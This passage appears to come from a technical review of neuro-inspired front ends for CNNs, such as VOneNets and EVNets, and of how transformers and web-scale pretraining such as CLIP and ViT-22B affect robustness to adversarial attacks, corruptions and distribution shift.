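The best-known front end is the VOneBlock, a simulated V1 that replaces the first block of an ordinary CNN to form a VOneNet. Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced it in 2020 in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, after comparing 30 ImageNet-trained CNNs. The better a network's features predicted the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons, the more accurate the network tended to be under weak white-box attacks, which use the network's own gradients. The correlation was 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks. The team built the VOneBlock to test whether making a network more like V1 would make it more robust.

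The VOneBlock has three stages, none of which learns anything. The first is a bank of 512 Gabor filters, each of the form

G(x, y) = 1/(2πσ_xσ_y) · exp[−½(x_r²/σ_x² + y_r²/σ_y²)] · cos(2πf x_r + φ)

where x_r = x cos θ + y sin θ and y_r = −x sin θ + y cos θ are the pixel coordinates turned through the filter's angle θ. The cosine draws the stripes, with f setting how many fit into a degree of visual angle and φ where they start. The exponential fades them out, over a width σ_x across the stripes and σ_y along them. These widths are σ_x = n_x/f and σ_y = n_y/f, so n_x and n_y express the filter's size in stripe cycles.

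Dapello and colleagues drew each filter's orientation (θ), spatial frequency (f) and envelope size (n_x and n_y) at random from distributions that physiologists had measured in macaque V1. They drew its phase (φ) from a uniform distribution. Each filter processes one colour channel of the image. The filters are 25 pixels wide, compared with 7 in ResNet-50's first layer, because V1 receptive fields vary far more in size and preferred stripe spacing than the filters a CNN learns.

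In the second stage, half of the channels act as simple cells and half as complex cells. If L_φ is the response of a filter with phase φ, then

simple cell: R = max(0, L_φ)

complex cell: R = √(L_φ² + L_(φ+π/2)²) / √2

A simple cell responds only when light and dark stripes fall in the right places. A complex cell combines two filters offset by a quarter of a cycle, so it responds to stripes of its preferred orientation and spacing regardless of their exact position.

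The third stage adds noise. When a monkey sees the same picture repeatedly, a V1 neuron's spike count varies from one presentation to the next, with a variance roughly equal to its mean, as in a Poisson distribution. The VOneBlock imitates this with

R_noisy ~ N(R, R)

which is a normal distribution whose variance equals the response. True Poisson counts are whole numbers and would cause gradient masking. The amount of noise depends on the scale of R, so the block first rescales its activity to match real neurons over 25 milliseconds, when the average response to a picture is 0.324 spikes. The standard deviation at that level is about 0.57, so a typical unit's output contains more noise than signal, and the back end has to combine many units. The noise stays on during both training and testing.

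A trainable layer then compresses the 512 channels to the number the back end expects, and training proceeds as usual.

### Large gains under attack, small ones on corruptions

Dapello and colleagues trained VOneNets on ImageNet with AlexNet, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S as back ends. All three became much more robust to attack. The researchers compared the ResNet-50 version, VOneResNet50, with the plain network and two training-based defences. The attack column averages six PGD attacks, two for each of three measures of perturbation size. The stronger ℓ∞ attack could change each pixel by up to 1/255, and the weaker one by up to a quarter of that.

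| Network | Clean (%) | Attacks (%) | Corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 |
| ResNet-50 trained on adversarial noise and stylized images | 74.1 | 17.3 | 52.6 |
| VOneResNet50 | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |

The main reported result is that putting the VOneBlock at the front of ResNet-50 raised average accuracy across attacks and corruptions by 18 points. Accuracy rose by 34.7 points under attack but only 1.2 points on corruptions, and it fell by 3.9 points on clean images. The VOneBlock is thus mainly a defence against weak attacks. Against those attacks it came close to adversarial training without the extra computation of generating attacks during training, and it kept far more clean accuracy.

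The small net gain on corruptions combines large gains on some types with large losses on others. Accuracy rose from 47.0% to 63.3% on pixelated images and from 29.6% to 34.6% on images with Gaussian noise. It fell from 43.6% to 30.1% on foggy images and from 38.8% to 28.5% on low-contrast images. The adversarially trained network also had its worst results on foggy and low-contrast images.

Attacks on a randomized network can fail just because its gradients are noisy, so Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradient samples at every attack step. Averaging many more samples and using a better step size lowered VOneResNet50's accuracy under the 1/255 attack only from about 29% to 26%, while plain ResNet-50 was below 1%. The gain is therefore probably real at this strength, but it mostly disappears under larger perturbations. In a later replication on ImageNet, a VOneResNet50 classified 30.4%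 of images correctly at 1/255 and 1.2% at 4/255.

### Where the robustness comes from

Dapello and colleagues changed or removed one part of the VOneBlock at a time and retrained the network to find out which parts mattered. The table shows the change in percentage points from the complete VOneResNet50.

| Change to the VOneBlock | Attacks | Corruptions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter settings drawn uniformly instead of from V1 data | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
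| No filters with fine stripes | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No filters with coarse stripes | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

Without noise, the network was only about 4 points more accurate under attack than plain ResNet-50, but it was slightly more accurate on clean and corrupted images than with noise. The noise therefore produces most of the network's resistance to attack.

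Dapello and colleagues found, however, that adding the same V1-like noise alone after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of the VOneNet's overall gain in robustness. The filters and noise together increase robustness by more than the sum of their separate effects. Most of the benefit also comes from training with noise rather than from confusing the attacker. When they trained with noise but switched it off during attack and testing, the network kept more than half of its gain under attack, so the later layers must have learned features that small perturbations disturb less.

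These results weaken the argument that led to the VOneBlock. Versions with and without noise predict V1 responses about equally well, yet their accuracy under attack differs by 30 points. Brain alignment measured this way therefore cannot explain most of the robustness. Dapello and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know when or why matching biology helps.

In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) tested a non-biological substitute for the VOneBlock on CIFAR-10, using a three-layer CNN as the back end and PGD attacks at the customary limit of 8/255. The network with the VOneBlock kept 9.5% accuracy under attack, compared with zero for the plain CNN and 31.5% for an adversarially trained one. They then replaced the VOneBlock with a scattering transform, a fixed cascade of wavelet filters derived from mathematics, not neural data, and added Gaussian noise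 of equal strength to every unit.

| Front end | Clean (%) | Under PGD at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock with V1-like noise | 58.7 | 9.5 |
| VOneBlock with uniform noise, four strengths | 63.0–64.1 | below 0.1 |
| Scattering transform, weaker uniform noise | 56.3 | 20.7 |
| Scattering transform, stronger uniform noise | 46.1 | 24.8 |
| None, adversarial training | 58.1 | 31.5 |

With the weaker noise, the scattering transform had more than twice the VOneBlock's accuracy under attack and only slightly lower clean accuracy. This kind of robustness therefore does not require careful calibration to monkey data. But the wavelets are small oriented wave patterns much like Gabor filters, so the general form of V1's filters may still matter. The form of the noise also mattered in the VOneBlock, where uniform noise gave no protection at the strengths tested.

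The experiment covers one small network, and its scores under attack may be too high. The VOneBlock scored 27.6% under AutoAttack, three times its score under plain PGD. AutoAttack is normally the harder test, so randomness in the network probably caused it to fail. The scattering networks show the same pattern. The PGD scores are more credible for both front ends, but they are still only upper limits on the worst-case score.

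### Does it matter that the filters match a monkey's?

Drawing filter settings uniformly is a useful control because it removes only the measured V1 statistics from the VOneBlock. Dapello and colleagues found that this change made no clear difference under attack and lowered accuracy on corrupted images by about one point. Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, found a larger effect on corruptions. They trained noise-free VOneNets with a ResNet-18 back end on Tiny ImageNet, drawing the settings either from V1 data or uniformly from the same range, and repeated each version four times.

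The uniform version was 8.72% less accurate on corrupted images in relative terms. Average accuracy over the 15 corruptions works out to 23.9% with biological sampling, 21.8% with uniform sampling and 22.1% for plain ResNet-18. The advantage of biological sampling is only about two points, but it appeared on all 15 corruptions, and the front end with uniform sampling did no better than having no front end. This is some of the clearest evidence from any front end that the biological detail itself contributes to robustness.

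The likely reason is that uniform sampling produces many filters that combine very fine stripes with a very small size, and these respond most strongly. Such combinations are rare in macaque V1, where size and stripe spacing are related. The back ends gave similar weights to similar filters in both versions, so the difference came mostly from how many filters of each kind there were. Barbulescu and colleagues rejected the explanation that biological sampling simply removes noise by blurring the image, because both versions have similar numbers of fine-striped filters and the biological version was also slightly better on clean images.

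Their study did not include attacks. It used small images and no simulated noise, so it does not conflict with the smaller effect on ImageNet, where the networks used larger images and simulated noise. It is unknown whether the advantage shrinks because of the larger dataset, the larger network or the noise.

Copying the whole population of V1 cells is not always best either. In *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions*, Baidya, Dapello and colleagues (2021) trained eight versions of the VOneBlock on Tiny ImageNet with a ResNet-18 back end. The table shows five of them and two ensembles that average the outputs of eight networks. The corruption figures are averages calculated from the published accuracies.

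| Network | Clean (%) | Noise (%) | Blur (%) | Weather (%) | Digital (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 58.9 | 21.6 | 17.9 | 25.5 | 27.2 |
| Standard VOneBlock | 52.3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 24.0 | 26.6 |
| VOneBlock without noise | 56.0 | 24.2 | 18.2 | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| Coarse stripes only | 39.0 | 31.3 | 33.5 | 19.0 | 26.6 |
| Medium stripes only | 49.3 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 25.7 | 32.0 |
| Fine stripes only | 54.6 | 26.2 | 16.6 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
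| Ensemble of eight plain ResNet-18s | 62.9 | 23.9 | 19.6 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Ensemble of the eight V1 versions | 59.3 | 34.6 | 27.0 | 30.0 | 33.3 |

Coarse filters make a network much better at blurred images, which contain little fine detail, but much worse at clean ones. On these averages, the noise-free and medium-stripe versions beat plain ResNet-18 in all four categories, though their smallest leads are only a few tenths of a point. Baidya and colleagues, however, report that no version did so. The noise-free result agrees with the ImageNet ablation, where removing the noise also helped with corruptions.

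The ensemble of different V1 versions was 38% more accurate, in relative terms, than a single ResNet-18 on corrupted images. It uses eight times the computation, so an ensemble of eight plain ResNet-18s is a fairer baseline. Accuracy over all 15 corruptions averages 31.0% for the V1 ensemble, 25.3% for the plain ensemble, and 27.9% for eight copies of the standard VOneNet, so the variety of front ends helped as well as the number of networks. The V1 ensemble gains 5.7 points over the plain one on corrupted images but loses 3.6 points on clean ones.

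Baidya and colleagues also tried to distill the ensemble into one network by training that network to reproduce the ensemble's outputs. A noise-free VOneNet trained this way did 13% better than ResNet-18 on corrupted images, in relative terms, with almost the same accuracy on clean images. Distillation did little for a plain ResNet-18, so a network needed a V1 front end to benefit. It also did little for the standard VOneNet, whose noise seemed to interfere.

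### Adding the retina and LGN

The VOneBlock simulates V1 but leaves out the visual processing that comes before it. In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) put a block simulating the retina and LGN in front of the VOneBlock, and tested the combination and each block alone on Tiny ImageNet. With a ResNet-18 back end, relative gains on corruptions were 12.7% for the retinal block, 10.3% for the VOneBlock and 18.1% for both. With VGG-16, an older CNN, they were 13.7%, 2.8% and 20.7%. The VOneBlock's contribution thus depended heavily on the back end, even though both were CNNs trained on the same small dataset. The combined front end was weakest on blur with ResNet-18 but strongest on blur with VGG-16.

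A year later, the same team moved to full ImageNet and a ResNet-50 back end. *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2025) introduces Early Vision Networks (EVNets). An EVNet places a new SubcorticalBlock, which models the retina and LGN, before a slightly modified VOneBlock.

The SubcorticalBlock starts with light adaptation,

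x_LA = (x − x̄) / x̄

where x̄ is the average pixel value of the whole image. Doubling the brightness of every pixel doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the output stays the same. The design originally used a local average, but when Piper and colleagues fitted it to data on LGN cells, the averaging region grew until it covered nearly the whole image.

The next step applies difference-of-Gaussians filters,

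w(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/r_c²) − (k_s/k_c) exp(−(x² + y²)/r_s²)

The first term is a small central spot of radius r_c, and the second is a wider surround of radius r_s. The ratio k_s/k_c sets the surround's strength relative to the centre. Light in the centre and light in the surround have opposite effects, so the filter responds much more to local differences in light than to even illumination.

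Contrast normalization then divides each response by the activity around it:

x_CN = x_DoG / (c₅₀ + √(x_DoG² ∗ w_CN))ⁿ

Here x_DoG is the filtered image, ∗ denotes convolution, and w_CN is a blurring kernel that averages the squared responses over a neighbourhood. The constant c₅₀ keeps the division stable where contrast is low, and n sets the strength of the normalization. The normalization shrinks strong responses most when they are surrounded by other strong responses.

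These operations run in four channels. Three simulate parvocellular (P) cells, which compare colours, and one simulates magnocellular (M) cells, which ignore colour. Piper and colleagues chose the constants by matching six measured properties of real LGN cells, such as the size of the receptive field's centre, without using classification accuracy.

The last step adds noise. Real LGN cells are less variable than V1 cells, so the SubcorticalBlock adds only a modest amount. The VOneBlock adds more, so that the total variance at the V1 stage equals the mean response.

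The units of the complete network, EVResNet50, respond to standard test patterns more like V1 than those of VOneResNet50 do, scoring 0.826 for similarity, compared with 0.754 for VOneResNet50 and 0.637 for ResNet-50. EVResNet50 is slightly worse than VOneResNet50 at predicting the responses of individual V1 neurons. Its shape bias is 48.9%, compared with 31.6% for VOneResNet50 and 18.8% for ResNet-50.

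### Which parts of an EVNet matter

Piper and colleagues removed parts of EVResNet50 in turn and tested each version using only the two weakest attack strengths under each of the three norms. The attack scores are therefore higher than those from their full set of attacks.

| Network | Attacks, reduced set (%) | Corruptions (%) | Domain shifts (%) | Clean (%) | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
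| Complete EVResNet50 | 53.8 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 70.5 | 48.9 |
| No VOneBlock | 51.8 | 42.7 | 38.2 | 71.6 | – |
| No subcortical noise | 48.5 | 41.9 | 37.4 | 72.6 | – |
| No P cells | 46.7 | 34.9 | 33.6 | 60.7 | 77.8 |
| No M cells | 54.0 | 42.2 | 38.2 | 70.3 | 49.9 |
| No light adaptation | 55.1 | 40.4 | 37.4 | 69.8 | 70.0 |
| No contrast normalization | 53.5 | 41.7 | 38.0 | 70.7 | 48.0 |

Removing the whole VOneBlock, the simulated V1, barely changed overall robustness. The average of the three robustness columns fell from 44.6% to 44.3%, and accuracy on both corrupted and clean images rose slightly. With the SubcorticalBlock present, the VOneBlock added only about two points under attack. VOneResNet50, which has a VOneBlock but no SubcorticalBlock, had a slightly lower average of 42.7%. The two blocks therefore seem to provide much the same benefit, even though the VOneBlock has hundreds of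 oriented filters and the SubcorticalBlock has only four channels with round filters.

Removing subcortical noise lowered accuracy under attack from 53.8% to 48.5%, even though Piper and colleagues increased the V1 noise to keep total variability at the V1 stage the same. The loss therefore reflects where the noise enters the network, not simply how much there is. As with the original VOneBlock, less noise at the start improved clean accuracy, here by about two points.

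Features that made the model more brain-like did not necessarily make it more robust. M cells and contrast normalization did the most to make its V1 responses realistic. Removing either one lowered the similarity score from 0.826 to about 0.77 but hardly changed robustness. Shape bias was an even poorer indicator of robustness. Removing the P cells raised it to 77.8%, but the network performed worse on clean images, attacks, corruptions and domain shifts.

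### With and without data augmentation

Piper and colleagues also combined their front end with PRIME, a data augmentation method that applies random transformations, drawn from broad distributions, to training pictures while keeping their categories recognisable. They trained ResNet-50 and EVResNet50 normally, then fine-tuned each with PRIME for another 50 epochs. Augmentation is a second source of robustness, and comparing the four networks gives the front end's marginal gain with and without it, in the same way as for scale.

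| Training | Network | Attacks (%) | Corruptions (%) | Domain shifts (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ResNet-50 | 8.3 | 39.1 | 33.3 | 75.4 |
| Standard | EVResNet50 | 28.3 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 70.4 |
| Standard | *Gain from the front end* | *+20.0* | *+2.8* | *+4.8* | *−5.0* |
| PRIME | ResNet-50 | 14.3 | 52.6 | 42.8 | 76.0 |
| PRIME | EVResNet50 | 30.7 | 53.2 | 44.2 | 72.0 |
| PRIME | *Gain from the front end* | *+16.4* | *+0.6* | *+1.4* | *−4.0* |
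| | *Interaction* | *−3.6* | *−2.2* | *−3.4* | *+1.0* |

Piper and colleagues average results on attacks, corruptions and domain shifts into a single Robustness Score. The front end raises this score by 9.3 points without PRIME augmentation and by 6.2 with it, and they conclude that the two methods are complementary. About two-thirds of the average gain remains with PRIME, but the share differs by category. The front end keeps 82% of its gain under attack, 21% on corruptions and 29% on domain shifts, so attacks account for nearly nine-tenths of the remaining gain. Because the score weights the three categories equally, a large gain in one can keep the average high when the other two have lost most of theirs.

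Measuring the gains as a share of errors removed leads to the same conclusion. Without PRIME, the front end removes 22% of errors under attack, 5% on corruptions and 7% on domain shifts. With PRIME, the figures are 19%, 1% and 2%. The PRIME-trained ResNet-50 and EVResNet50 are almost equally accurate on corrupted photographs. EVResNet50 loses less of its clean accuracy to corruptions (18.8 points, against 23.4 for ResNet-50), but most of that difference arises because its clean accuracy is four points lower.

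PRIME alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy on corruptions by 13.5 points, far more than the front end did, probably by training the network to ignore many of the same changes that the front end helps with. Random transformations like PRIME's are much less useful against an attack that searches for the worst possible change. PRIME alone added only 6 points under such attacks, which left more room for the front end to help.

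With PRIME, VOneResNet50 matched EVResNet50 on corruptions and domain shifts despite its simpler front end, scoring 53.4% and 44.3%. Its clean accuracy was two points higher. Adding the SubcorticalBlock helped only under attack, by two points.

The averages within each category also hide large differences. The attack score covers four strengths under each norm. Without PRIME, EVResNet50 scores about 37 points higher than ResNet-50 at the two weaker strengths, but only about 2.5 points higher at the two stronger ones, where both networks fail almost completely. At an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, EVResNet50 classifies 3.0% of images correctly and ResNet-50 0.2%. A different choice of strengths could have made the average gain almost twice as large or nearly negligible.

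The domain-shift score combines five datasets, three of which were generated algorithmically from ordinary photographs. Without PRIME, most of the gain comes from two of these three, ImageNet-Drawing (13 points) and ImageNet-Cartoon (about 6 points). On the two datasets of real renditions, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, EVResNet50 gained 2.7 points and lost 0.6 points respectively. The evidence that the front end helps with natural distribution shift is therefore weak, even without PRIME augmentation.

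PRIME is an imperfect stand-in for web-scale data because it produces new versions of the same 1.3 million photographs, with no new objects, viewpoints or real drawings, and leaves the architecture and labels unchanged. Web collections contain many renditions, so web-scale pretraining could make the front end's help with renditions more redundant than PRIME does. On corruptions, it could make that help either more or less redundant. PRIME deliberately distorts its pictures, whereas most photographs on the web are fairly clean, so a web-trained network might have learned less of what the front end supplies. The calculation shows that a front end's gains can overlap with those from a non-biological method, and that the overlap is much smaller under attack, but it cannot show how the front end's gains interact with scale.

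### Other back ends, and the argument from scale

Piper and colleagues also attached the EVNet front end to two other CNNs, EfficientNet-B0 and CORnet-Z. Both are compact and have lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50, so they don't extend the test to larger models. The attack figures again come from the reduced set.

| Back end | Clean accuracy without the front end (%) | Change in clean accuracy | Gain under attack | Gain on corruptions | Gain on domain shifts |
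|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORnet-Z | 53.2 | −8.5 | +13.5 | +3.3 | +1.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 68.1 | −6.7 | +24.7 | +3.8 | +4.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4 | −5.0 | +37.4 | +2.8 | +4.8 |

Across these three networks, as the back end becomes more accurate, the front end's gain under attack grows, its loss of clean accuracy shrinks, and its gain on corruptions stays at about three or four points. This is mildly encouraging for biological priors. But the networks differ in design as well as accuracy, and all three were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so the comparison provides little evidence about much larger models and none about much larger datasets.

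Piper and colleagues address the argument that scale makes built-in knowledge unnecessary. They refer to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually overtake methods built on human knowledge of a problem. They reply that scale has not produced more brain-like vision, citing earlier work in which similarity to the primate visual cortex levels off as models grow and architectures with stronger biological priors often match the brain better than transformers do.

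This defends biological priors as a way to model the brain, but Sutton's argument concerns performance. A large model could be less brain-like than an EVNet and still be more robust, and the EVNet ablations show that brain alignment and robustness can change independently. Piper and colleagues also present their approach as an alternative to vision transformers, but they used only CNNs as back ends, as did all the other front-end studies described here.

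## Transformers and web-scale pretraining raise robustness without biology, 2021–2026

Between 2021 and 2026, image classifiers became much more robust to corruptions and natural distribution shifts without using biological priors. Many of them used transformers instead of CNNs, and the largest training sets grew to billions of images. Any test of what a biological prior adds today has to start from these models.

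### Transformers against convolutional networks

Convolution is a useful precedent because, like a simulated V1, it builds an assumption about vision into the network. The vision transformer leaves most of that assumption out. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) compared transformers with ResNets of similar size. Some models were pretrained only on ImageNet and others on ImageNet-21k or JFT, and all were then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

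When pretrained on ImageNet alone, the transformers were less accurate than the ResNets on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, and making them larger did not help. With ImageNet-21k, most transformers beat the ResNets on corrupted images, and with JFT their lead grew. Transformers' errors fell faster with model size than ResNets' errors did, but only with JFT. The benefit of convolution reversed as the pretraining data grew, although the two designs differ in more than convolution. Robustness mostly followed clean accuracy, so part of the transformers' lead comes from better general recognition.

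In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, Paul and Chen (2021) compared a large transformer with a large ResNet, both pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The two models had almost equal clean accuracy on ImageNet, 85.2% for the transformer and 84.7% for the ResNet. The transformer's mean corruption error was 45.5, against 58.3 for the ResNet. Even a ResNet-50 trained with two augmentation methods designed for ImageNet-C had a higher error, 53.6. On ImageNet-A, the transformer classified 28.1% of images correctly, more than four times the ResNet's share. This result conflicts with that of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, who saw transformers lead on ImageNet-A only after pretraining on JFT.

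The transformers lost their advantage on images with severely reduced contrast, and the large transformer did slightly worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on a test of how easily a changed background misleads a network. The transformers and ResNets also used different optimizers and regularization, so self-attention may not account for the whole difference in robustness.

Transformers also differ considerably in robustness. *Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared designs trained on ImageNet alone. DeiT-B, a plain vision transformer trained with heavy data augmentation, had a mean corruption error of 48.5. Swin-B, which restricts attention to local windows, had a higher error of 54.5 despite being more accurate on clean images. DeiT-B's score is close to that of Paul and Chen's transformer, which was trained on about ten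 times as many images, so a good training recipe can replace some of the data.

Tian and colleagues then restored some convolution by letting neighbouring patches overlap and adding small convolutions inside each transformer block. These changes reduced the mean corruption error of a small Swin from 62.0 to 54.1 and that of a small DeiT from 54.6 to 52.3. Built-in local processing can still help a transformer trained on 1.3 million images, but these experiments did not include larger training sets.

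### Fifty-two models and ninety people

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. Five of the sets are sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, stylized pictures and cue-conflict images, and the other twelve are photographs with changes such as noise, blur, low contrast or rotation. In 85,120 trials, participants saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and picked one of 16 everyday categories. A noise pattern followed each picture to limit further processing in the brain, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass, but people might do better with more time.

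| Model | Training images | Accuracy over the 17 sets (%) | Error consistency with people (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9 | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 1.3 million | 50.1 | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50, SWSL | 940 million | 67.7 | 0.211 |
| BiT-M, a ResNet-101 | 14 million | 67.2 | 0.252 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3 | 0.206 |
| CLIP, with a ViT-B | 400 million | 70.8 | 0.281 |
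| Noisy Student, a large CNN | 300 million | 82.9 | 0.169 |

The best transformer was more accurate than the average person. Noisy Student, a CNN, was far more accurate still, so attention was not necessary to exceed the average person's accuracy. In a regression over all 52 models, training on more data than ImageNet contains had a strong effect on accuracy. Being a transformer had no significant effect of its own, although it interacted with the amount of data.

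The two ResNet-50s trained on 1.3 million and 940 million images show the effect of data most clearly, because they share an architecture, though not a training method. Accuracy was almost 12 percentage points higher with the larger dataset, while κ was practically the same. Noisy Student was the most accurate model, but its errors were less like people's than those of an ordinary ResNet-50. More data can therefore make a network more robust without making it more human-like.

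The average combines two patterns. On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs), people were still more robust than most models, and more accurate models made more human-like errors. On the other twelve, models had overtaken people, and further gains in accuracy did not make their errors more human-like.

CLIP had the highest κ. To find out why, Geirhos and colleagues used CLIP to relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. This did not make the ResNet-50 more robust, so better labels are an unlikely explanation. A version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 as its image network also did very poorly on most of the 17 sets. The benefit seemed to depend on combining CLIP's training method with a transformer.

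They had mixed feelings about the effect of data. They found it somewhat disappointing that simply adding images worked so well when neuroscience and cognitive science had proposed so many changes to the architecture. They cite the paper that introduced the VOneBlock as one example of these proposals.

### What made CLIP robust to natural shifts

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network trained together on pictures and their captions. Training pulls each picture's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's vector with those for phrases such as "a photo of a dog". This method, called zero-shot classification, requires no further training on ImageNet labels. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, the model reduced the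 gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shift by up to 75%, averaged over seven test sets.

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in so many ways that the cause was unclear. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five candidates: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the phrases used at test time, and the contrastive loss that pulls pictures and captions together. They measured effective robustness,

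ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_ImageNet(f))

where f is the model and β is a curve, fitted to ImageNet-trained models, that predicts accuracy under shift from ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one ResNet-50 on the pictures and text using CLIP's method, and another on the same pictures with ordinary category labels. Both had about the same effective robustness, well below that of the original CLIP. Starting with CLIP's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

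They then kept the images but removed most of the language, using 15 million Flickr pictures on which CLIP training was already known to produce effective robustness. They trained a transformer first on the pictures without text, then on category labels found by searching the captions for category names. Only 11% of the captions yielded a label. The transformer scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training with all the captions. Effective robustness was similar for both.

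Changing the test phrases made no real difference, and contrastive training on ImageNet pictures produced little or no effective robustness. Earlier work had shown that training on a random subset of the data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. That left the kind of training images as the main cause of the robustness. Captions helped indirectly, by allowing training on varied pictures that nobody had sorted into categories.

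These experiments used far less data than the original CLIP, and their networks were much less accurate, so captions could matter more at full scale. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) revisited the question and, as its title indicates, attributes more of the robustness to captions. The conclusion from the earlier experiments also applies only to natural shifts. Fang and colleagues note that the choice of image network in CLIP had not affected effective robustness on such shifts, whereas it mattered a great deal on the mostly artificial distortions in Geirhos and colleagues' study.

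### Were the test images already in the training data?

If CLIP's robustness comes from the kind of images it was trained on, it might do well on sketches merely because it saw nearly identical ones in training. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this with LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's own training set. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training images, correctly classifying up to 69% of those with a duplicate in the training data but 35% of those with no close counterpart.

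They then retrained CLIP without the similar images. For every test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that picture. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images and left the test sketches as unfamiliar to CLIP as they are to an ImageNet-trained model.

The retrained CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to score about 14%. The retrained CLIP still led by about 31 percentage points, so close copies explain only a small part of its advantage. On ImageNet-R, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

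This rules out copying as the main explanation but not familiarity with sketches in general. For a test sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar dog sketches but kept sketches of cats and chairs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not try to remove every sketch, because that would require a nearly perfect way to recognise one and a decision about borderline cases such as tattoos. CLIP may therefore have learned from other sketches how drawings relate to objects, a real ability but one that depends on having seen drawings.

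### Shape bias and size

In 2023, Google researchers trained ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, on about 4 billion labelled images. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reports a shape bias of 87% after fine-tuning on ImageNet, then the highest on record for a vision model. People score 96%. ViT-22B has no biological component, yet its shape bias exceeds that of EVResNet50, a biologically designed network that scores 48.9%.

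Larger models don't always have a higher shape bias. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) compares two related CLIP models with about 5 and 8 billion parameters. The larger one was more accurate but had a markedly lower shape bias. CLIP models built on ResNets had a lower shape bias than all those built on transformers, but attention isn't essential for a high shape bias. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) describes a CNN with very large filters whose shape bias was higher than that of a Swin transformer. The paper explains that networks rely more on shape when large filters or global attention let them combine information across a wide area.

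A high shape bias does not make a network robust. Geirhos and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training steadily raised shape bias, but the network with the strongest adversarial training was less accurate on distorted images than an ordinary ResNet-50.

After fine-tuning, ViT-22B classified 83.7% of ImageNet-C images correctly, compared with 70.1% for a large transformer of ordinary size. The next table shows results under natural shifts, using a linear classifier trained on top of each frozen network. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

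| Vision transformer | Parameters | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 0.09 billion | 80.2 | 75.0 | 31.2 | 46.0 |
| L/16 | 0.3 billion | 86.7 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 63.8 |
| G/14 | 1.8 billion | 89.0 | 91.7 | 78.8 | 69.6 |
| e/14 | 3.9 billion | 89.3 | 94.3 | 81.6 | 71.5 |
| ViT-22B | 21.7 billion | 89.5 | 94.3 | 83.8 | 74.3 |

Accuracy on ImageNet-R had stopped improving by the last step, with fewer than 6% of images still misclassified. On ObjectNet, a quarter of images were still misclassified, and accuracy was still rising. How much a biological prior could still improve accuracy therefore depends heavily on the test.

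### The baseline since 2023

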